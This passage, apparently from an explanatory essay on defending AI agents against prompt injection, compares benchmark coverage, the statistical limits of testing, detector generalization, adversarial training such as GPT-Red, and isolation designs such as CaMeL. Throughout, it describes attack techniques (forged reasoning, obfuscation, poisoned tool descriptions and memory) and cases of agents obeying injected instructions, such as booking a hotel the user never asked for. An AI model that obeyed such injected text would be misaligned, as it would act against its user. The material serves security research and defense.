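The benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers two of its four cells only partly, and without those two the figure falls to 17%. Three more jailbreak benchmarks added no new cells. But the six cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, or about 80%.

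Both figures are correct, but they weight the cells differently. The first weights all cells equally, so an empty one counts as much as one with 125 attack types. The second weights each cell by the attention researchers have given it. Iyer and colleagues prefer the first because, they argue, a neglected cell may be just as dangerous as a popular one. That is reasonable for somebody deciding which benchmark to build next. But 25% is not an estimate of how much of the real risk the benchmarks address, since nobody knows how attacks on deployed systems are distributed over the grid.

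The 80% is especially misleading for agents. HarmBench's jailbreak cells contain 364 of the 409 attack types. The cells that InjecAgent and AgentDojo reach contain the other 45, or 9% of the taxonomy's 507 types. The collection has no attack for 106 of those 507 types.

The two figures also don't measure how thoroughly a benchmark tests a cell. HarmBench has 18 attack methods for cells that contain 364 attack types. AgentDojo gets full credit for two cells, and its 629 test cases use five injection phrasings, according to Iyer and colleagues. The 80% is therefore the share of attack types that are in the same cell as an attack from some benchmark, which is a much weaker claim than that 80% of attack types have been tested.

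Iyer and colleagues put InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells of their table, although they write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. Only HarmBench is separate from the others. They list no attack types in one of the shared cells, stealing information by indirect injection, and call it a gap in the literature. But EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack both seem to belong there. The cell probably has no attack types because the researchers filed nearly all indirect injections under hijacking.

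The bottom row is a more serious gap. In one published attack, OverThink, the attacker makes a reasoning model produce up to 46 times as many tokens as normal while its answer stays correct. A benchmark that only checks answers would not detect this. Adding more prompts wouldn't help, because the developer would need to measure tokens, time and cost as well.

### Curated templates and live attackers

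Damianakis and Psounis compared benchmarks by how their attacks are constructed, using the six classes of PIAtlas. They count a benchmark as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates belong to that class. The table gives the percentage of templates in each class for three agent benchmarks, for all thirteen benchmarks together, and for 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant.

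| Source | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| LLMail-Inject | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

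AgentDojo covers four of the six classes used here (67%), but only two of the 24 cells in Iyer and colleagues' grid (8%). A coverage percentage therefore means very little unless the grid is given with it.

None of these three agent benchmarks contains scenario framing. A model could resist every attack in all of them and still obey an injection that sets up a fictional situation. Only two of the thirteen sources use injections from all six classes, and those two have only 154 and 20 templates.

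The last two rows differ most in obfuscation, which appears in 69% of the competition's templates and 5% of the benchmarks'. Participants in the competition attacked a simulated assistant whose defenses included classifiers that screened incoming text and a second model that acted as a judge. They could revise their attacks after seeing how the defenses responded. Hiding an instruction makes sense when a filter might catch it, but most benchmark templates didn't have to get past one.

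Part of the gap comes from Agent Security Bench, the largest source of benchmark templates, which has essentially no obfuscation. Leaving it out raises the benchmark share to about 9%, still far below 69%.

Damianakis and Psounis themselves raise a larger caveat, that the comparison rests on one competition. It involved one kind of assistant, and the sample pools different scenarios and levels of defense. The 69% also describes what people submitted rather than what worked, as only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal. Attackers facing other defenses might choose differently. In the Gray Swan competition, which ran without vendors' filters, obfuscation was only an average strategy. Still, the LLMail-Inject data establish that a benchmark's mix of attacks can be very unlike the mix used against a defended product.

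### What no successes in n attempts establishes

Suppose a developer runs n attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n attacks are tried and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 3% after 100 failed attacks and 0.3% after 1,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

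The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the ones tested. If a developer tests 1,000 templates with the benchmarks' mix, about 50 of them use obfuscation. If all 1,000 fail, the developer can report a bound of 0.3%, but the bound for obfuscated attacks alone is 5.8%, because it rests on only 50 failures. An attacker who obfuscates 69% of the time, as in LLMail-Inject, could therefore succeed on about 4% of attempts, more than ten times the reported bound, without contradicting the test. The test sets no bound for classes of attack that are missing from the suite.

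Near-copies also weaken the result because they are not independent. Suppose 2,000 prompts consist of five constructions with 400 tool names each, and the tool name makes no difference to the model. The 2,000 failed attacks then amount to five independent observations, and the upper bound is 45% instead of 0.15%. Real suites fall somewhere between these two cases, but readers can't tell where if a developer reports only the number of prompts.

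Even a valid bound limits only the success rate per attempt, not the chance of an eventual breach. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This follows from how the bound is defined. If the true success rate equals the bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did will probably get through.

### MITRE's warnings about coverage

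Security teams faced the same problem with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attacker behavior, long before AI agents. The catalog's design document, *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), calls coverage of every technique "unrealistic" and warns against using the catalog as a checklist. Strom and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to cover every procedure within one technique, since defenders can't know them all in advance. For example, an intruder can learn a computer's network settings by running ipconfig. A team that logs ipconfig may consider the technique covered, but the intruder can get the same details with a PowerShell command. Strom and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims coverage to be able to explain which procedures it includes.

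Many teams still report coverage as a heatmap that shows a technique in green if they have a detection rule for it. "90% coverage" then means at least one rule for 90% of techniques (Virkud, 2024). MITRE's October 2026 release lists 227 techniques for company networks, so 205 rules could reach 90% while missing most of the 479 sub-techniques.

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) tested whether such coverage is comparable across products. They examined how three commercial sets of detection rules and one written by volunteers labeled 37 specific threats. Two products that covered the same technique did not consistently cover the same threats. One vendor, Cisco, warns customers in a note in its *MITRE ATT&CK® Coverage Map* that being able to see a technique does not ensure detection or protection every time it occurs.

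MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense now proposes a finer measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each technique into implementations, the distinct ways of carrying it out. An intruder can create a scheduled task on Windows through PowerShell, from the command line or by editing the registry, and each method leaves different traces. If a team's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, the team reports 2/8. The measure also scores how hard each detection is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity. Feffer notes that two organizations can show the same green box on a heatmap but have very different capabilities.

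OWASP's categories for agents are at least as broad as ATT&CK's techniques. A vendor could mark ASI01, agent goal hijack, as covered after testing only plain injections and none with forged reasoning. One test based on the Slack AI attack would count toward three of the ten agent risks if the vendor matched it generously. So complete coverage of the OWASP list can mean anything from a handful of tests to a serious program. Akto's 4,000 probes suggest more than a handful of tests, but the number doesn't show how many constructions or routes they include.

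### What a useful claim would state

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* advises testers to decide in advance which layers of the system to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. It also tells them to report the categories they did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings".

The arithmetic above suggests that testers should also tell buyers which parameters they varied and whether the suite covers single values, pairs or larger combinations. The number of distinct constructions matters more than the number of prompts. Results may not carry over to other setups, so testers should name the model, the agent software and the defenses that were switched on. They should also explain where the attacks came from, since an upper bound applies only to attacks of that kind.

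The developer of the meeting-notes assistant might make the following claim. The developer tested one named version of the assistant, with its usual defenses on, against the 30 combinations in the pairwise table, making 59 independently worded attempts for each combination, or 1,770 in total. The assistant never carried out the attacker's request, so for any one combination, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 5% for wordings produced in the same way. The developer did not test the other 210 combinations, text hidden in images, attacks that run up computing costs, or attackers who revise their text after each failure.

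## Does a defense against one attack stop its variations?

A defense that stops the meeting-notes email may not stop the same command in a calendar invitation, or the same email with a forged system notice. The parametric view predicts that a defense is certain to generalize across a parameter only if its decision does not depend on that parameter. For example, a check on outgoing addresses works the same way whatever the email's wording, while a filter that reads the email needs testing on each new wording.

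### What detectors learn

A detector is usually a small classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does and drops whatever looks like an injection. Its developers train it on examples labeled as attacks or harmless text, and it can use any feature that separates the two groups. If most of the attacks tell the model to ignore its instructions, the detector can rely on that wording. It can also rely on position if the attacks always come at the end of a document, or on format if the attacks and the harmless texts come from different datasets.

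Tests that change one of these features at a time confirm that detection depends on them. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a detector that searches for known patterns caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly override earlier instructions, but only about 37% of indirect injections that read like ordinary requests. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave detectors the same web pages in different formats, each with the full injection. In Markdown, a simple text format, the share of attacks caught fell by 14 to 16 percentage points.

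Leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time is a harder test. *When Benchmarks Lie* did this with 18 datasets, training classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. Without having trained on InjecAgent attacks, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B recognized 98.9% of them, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B recognized none. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector could easily learn to recognize the dataset instead of the attack. That may not fully explain the failures, though, since removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the results. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap between datasets used in training and those left out.

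In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts and tested them on three unfamiliar collections. No detector was best on all three. On the collection whose harmless prompts deliberately contain suspicious words, a simple model based on word frequencies beat the neural networks, with a macro-F1 of 0.81 (the average of a detector's scores on attacks and on harmless text, where 1 is perfect). Adding flags for typical attack phrases raised the same model's score on familiar prompts from 0.60 to 0.64, but lowered its score on this collection from 0.81 to 0.62. Because the training set was so small, the size of this drop may not apply to commercial detectors.

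Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors, including Meta's, on the kind of text an agent receives from its tools. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code answers, but thirteenth on AgentDojo.

The table compares results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks in the three studies.

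| Study and detector | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Benchmarks Lie*, classifiers on four models | AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Akinrele and Gowda, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model | Macro-F1 | 0.95 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Liu, PIGuard | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms | 95.1% (BIPIA) | 2.1% (AgentDojo), 52.7% (τ-bench) |

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but as short standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside product names in customer-service tool results from the benchmark τ-bench. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the texts containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Only nine attacks were new to it, so the small difference means little, but training on an attack's wording clearly didn't help much once the surrounding text changed.

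Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, but on none of the attacks in either benchmark. It caught 82.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. That probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench, although its documentation mentions no training on agent data. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough public training data for anyone to compare it with the benchmarks.

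Detectors do better when new attacks combine the same kinds of parts as the attacks they were trained on. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies injections that wait for a trigger, and its generator builds them from five sets of components. The researchers held back 30% of each set during training, and their detector still caught 88.0% of the attacks built from unseen components, with false alarms on 4.7% of harmless texts. The detector in *BASIS* that transferred among six attack types had a similar advantage, since most of the six came from one template. Detectors can apparently learn to ignore features that vary in their training data, but the training doesn't teach them to ignore a feature that stayed constant, such as whether the attack sits in an email or in a product name.

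*AlignSentinel* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by checking whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, instead of whether the text contains an instruction. It made almost no errors on tool-use attacks from a second benchmark. This is a better test because a conflict with the task does not depend on any particular phrase, though a classifier still has to judge from the text whether there is a conflict.

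A model can also recognize an attack and still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* asked fifteen models to identify injections in web pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the detection test.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can instead train the agent's own model to resist attacks. In instruction-hierarchy training, they rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results, then train the model on conflicts between these sources and reward it for following the higher-ranking one. Each SecAlign training example contains an input with an injection, a response that does the user's task, and a response that obeys the attacker. Training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Both methods are meant to teach a general rule about sources, but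 the model has to learn that rule from particular attacks.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, tested how well SecAlign's training generalizes. They used Meta's version, which was trained on attacks mostly in retrieved documents rather than tool results. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average attack success rate from 46.9% to 0.2% on InjecAgent, from 60.6% to 17.5% on Agent Security Bench, and from 6.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues call this poor generalization, which seems fair for Agent Security Bench, where about one attack in six still worked, but too harsh for InjecAgent, where almost none did.

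Instruction-hierarchy training left a larger gap. It taught GPT-5.1 to rank sources but not to recognize a convincing forgery of one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model resisted only 5.2% of attacks that forged its own reasoning, even though OpenAI had given it substantial training of this kind.

OpenAI's response was to generate a much wider range of attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searched for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. GPT-Red extends the idea to many kinds of agent. Each round of its training works roughly as follows:

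1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a place where outside content enters, such as an email body.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to post a password to an outside address. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
3. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues the task.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both models then update.

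In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. The researchers then trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses to produce more varied attacks, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6.

The best evidence on whether broader attacks produce broader robustness is a controlled experiment on direct injections, in which Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against different attackers. A defender trained against an attacker that was trained alongside it became more robust on separate tests than one trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could revise its attempts.

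The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and all of their agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, so its defenses generalized, but far from completely. It resisted every human-written attack in the Gray Swan competition dataset, though people had written those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to this one.

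The most striking improvement is weaker evidence of generalization. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the forged-reasoning attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. But an early version of GPT-Red had discovered this kind of attack, and OpenAI had been training its models on GPT-Red's attacks ever since. The result shows that a model can learn to resist a kind of attack that is included in its training. Similarly, OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used in training.

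The training also covers only some kinds of attack. GPT-Red is allowed to edit one tool result or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent, which rules out some of the skill-file attacks described earlier. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that unfold over several turns, and that people may find classes of attack it has missed. A practical advantage is that OpenAI found no loss in the model's normal capabilities.

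Adaptive attackers have defeated many defenses whose developers had reported strong results. A defense's success against a fixed set of attacks is therefore at best an upper limit on the protection it gives.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

System designs do not require the model to recognize an attack. CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the agent's work between two models and an ordinary program. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the process has four steps:

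1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls in variables, whose contents the privileged model does not see.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, the program sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. Each value has a label that records where it came from. Before running a tool, the interpreter checks the labels of the tool's inputs against a policy.

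When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the program fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarize them and displays the answer. It has no step for sending anything. Even if the quarantined model tries to follow the attacker's command to send the meeting notes, they aren't sent, because that model can only return text. The result is the same whether the attack is a plain command, a forged system notice or gibberish found by numerical optimization.

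The labels in the last step are a form of information-flow control, an older technique from computer security. FIDES, another system from 2025, is built around it. Labels have an order, Trusted ⊑ Untrusted, and a value computed from two others takes the less trusted of their labels:

label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ picks the later label in the order. A summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted. A policy might then require the recipient of any outgoing message to be trusted. A second pair of labels, Low ⊑ High, does the same for secrecy, so a policy can keep private notes out of messages to strangers. FIDES also lets its planning model see some untrusted information in restricted types. A yes-or-no answer, for instance, has no room for an instruction, although it can still be the wrong answer.

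If these designs work regardless of how an attack is constructed, their results should vary little from one attack template to another. Ji and colleagues tested this with four AgentDojo templates on agents that used GPT-4o. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the four templates, and the share of user tasks completed without an attack.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success | Tasks completed |
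|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.7–47.7% | 80.4% |
| Tool Filter | A model chooses the necessary tools in advance | 0.8–6.8% | 70.1% |
| LlamaFirewall | A model checks whether actions fit the task | 0.7–4.3% | 77.3% |
| Task Shield | Models check instructions and tool calls against the task | 0.1–2.1% | 83.5% |
| CaMeL | A program fixed in advance, with two separate models | 0.8–1.7% | 59.8% |

Without a defense, the best template worked 13 times as often as the worst. With CaMeL, it worked twice as often, and both rates were very low. This fits the prediction, even though Ji and colleagues had switched off the CaMeL protections that need manual configuration.

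However, Task Shield did about as well without reducing the number of tasks completed, so the table alone is not a strong argument for CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL, Task Shield depends for its security on models that read the attacker's text, and an attacker can write instructions for those models too. When Ji and colleagues did this, attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.4% against Task Shield, and from 1.0% to 4.5% against MELON, another defense that relies on a model's behavior. Task Shield also used about 60 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

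CaMeL's main drawback is inflexibility. The agent writes its program before it reads anything, so it can't easily change course afterwards. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, where each choice often depends on earlier results, completion fell from 70% to 25%. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in other defenses when they tested eight on tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Many had looked effective on older benchmarks because they suppressed outside content, which those benchmarks' tasks rarely needed. None of the eight was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

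### What the designs still depend on

Whether CaMeL stops an attack depends on what the attacker requests, not how the request is worded. If the user's task already involves sending money, the program contains a payment step, and the attacker only has to change the recipient or the amount. Ji and colleagues rewrote AgentDojo's attacks to use tools that the user's task was likely to need. The success rate against CaMeL doubled, from 0.95% to 1.90%. That is only about nine more successes in 949 attempts, but it suggests that attackers can gain by targeting those tools. A policy on the recipient's label could stop some of these attacks, but such policies were among the parts switched off.

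How an attack is delivered also still matters, because someone has to assign the labels. Ji and colleagues follow earlier work in treating tool descriptions and the agent's memory as trusted. If an attacker can write to either one, the attacker's text is labeled trusted and no later check will block it. On Agent Security Bench, where the attacker supplies tools that resemble legitimate ones, CaMeL's average attack success rate was 7.2%, compared with 1.2% on AgentDojo. Persistence creates the same problem if the agent saves an untrusted note without its label.

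An implementation can also leak text between the two models through error handling, even though the design forbids it. In one of the AgentDojo cases, the user asked for a restaurant booking based on ratings. CaMeL's program tried to convert a review into a number and failed. The error message quoted the review, including an instruction to reserve a particular hotel. The privileged model read the message to repair its program, and added the hotel reservation.

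False data within a permitted flow is harder to fix. In agent data injection, if the software labels the forged message from Alice as genuine, the policy approves the attacker's address. If it labels the whole mailbox as untrusted, the policy blocks the genuine address too, and the user has to confirm it. Labels can help when the user has said which source to trust. In the disputed refund, a policy could require the amount to come from the order record so that the buyer's claims couldn't change it, but somebody has to write that rule for that task.

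### Simpler restrictions

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" (2025) is a rule of thumb with the same logic. An agent is open to data theft when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, whatever the attack's wording or search method. The meeting-notes assistant has all three, and taking away its ability to contact outsiders would protect the notes.

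The rule against giving an assistant untrusted content, private data and a way to send messages all at once only covers requests to send data out. An assistant that can't send anything can still delete notes or falsify a summary. The rule can also fail across sessions. One session may read an untrusted web page and save a note, and another may read that note while it has access to private files and outgoing mail. The second session has all three parts only if the developer counts saved memory as untrusted content.

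*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such restrictions on six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, all running the same model. Cutting off network access lowered attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered completion of legitimate tasks by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode lowered completion by 34 points. Both restrictions remove a capability that both attacks and ordinary work use. Blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced attacks while task completion rose. But the list stops an attack only if it uses a listed command, and in some tasks the agent could reach the forbidden result through another command or tool that was still allowed.

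These settings protect only the people who use them, and about half of the security mechanisms that Zhu and colleagues confirmed in 40 coding agents were off by default. Letting the agent act without asking for approval helped it finish more tasks but also raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%.

### Train across the range, or stop depending on it?

If attacks are settings of a few parameters, a developer can generate the whole range of attacks and train on it, or build a defense whose decision doesn't depend on the parameters that attackers change most easily.

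Training reduces an agent's usefulness less than the alternative does, and GPT-5.6 is a good example of its success. It also works where the agent has to read untrusted text and act on what it learns, which is where CaMeL struggles. But the developer has to know the range of attacks to train against, and in GPT-5.1's case that range did not include forged reasoning. Even for attacks within the range, training makes success less likely but not impossible.

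A defense that doesn't depend on an attack's wording gives a firmer guarantee but covers less. A developer can state exactly which actions untrusted text cannot cause, and the guarantee still holds when an attack is constructed in a new way. It does require correct labels, a complete policy and an implementation without leaks. These are ordinary engineering problems that a developer can inspect in a way that isn't possible with a model's judgment.

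The stronger case is for using fixed checks that don't depend on what the attack says wherever an action is harmful or irreversible and the rule is easy to state, and training the model to handle the rest. In the meeting-notes assistant, a fixed check can require approval before the assistant deletes files or sends anything to a new address. No such rule can protect the summary, because the user wants the emails to influence it and an attacker's email is one of them, so the developer has to rely on the model's training there.
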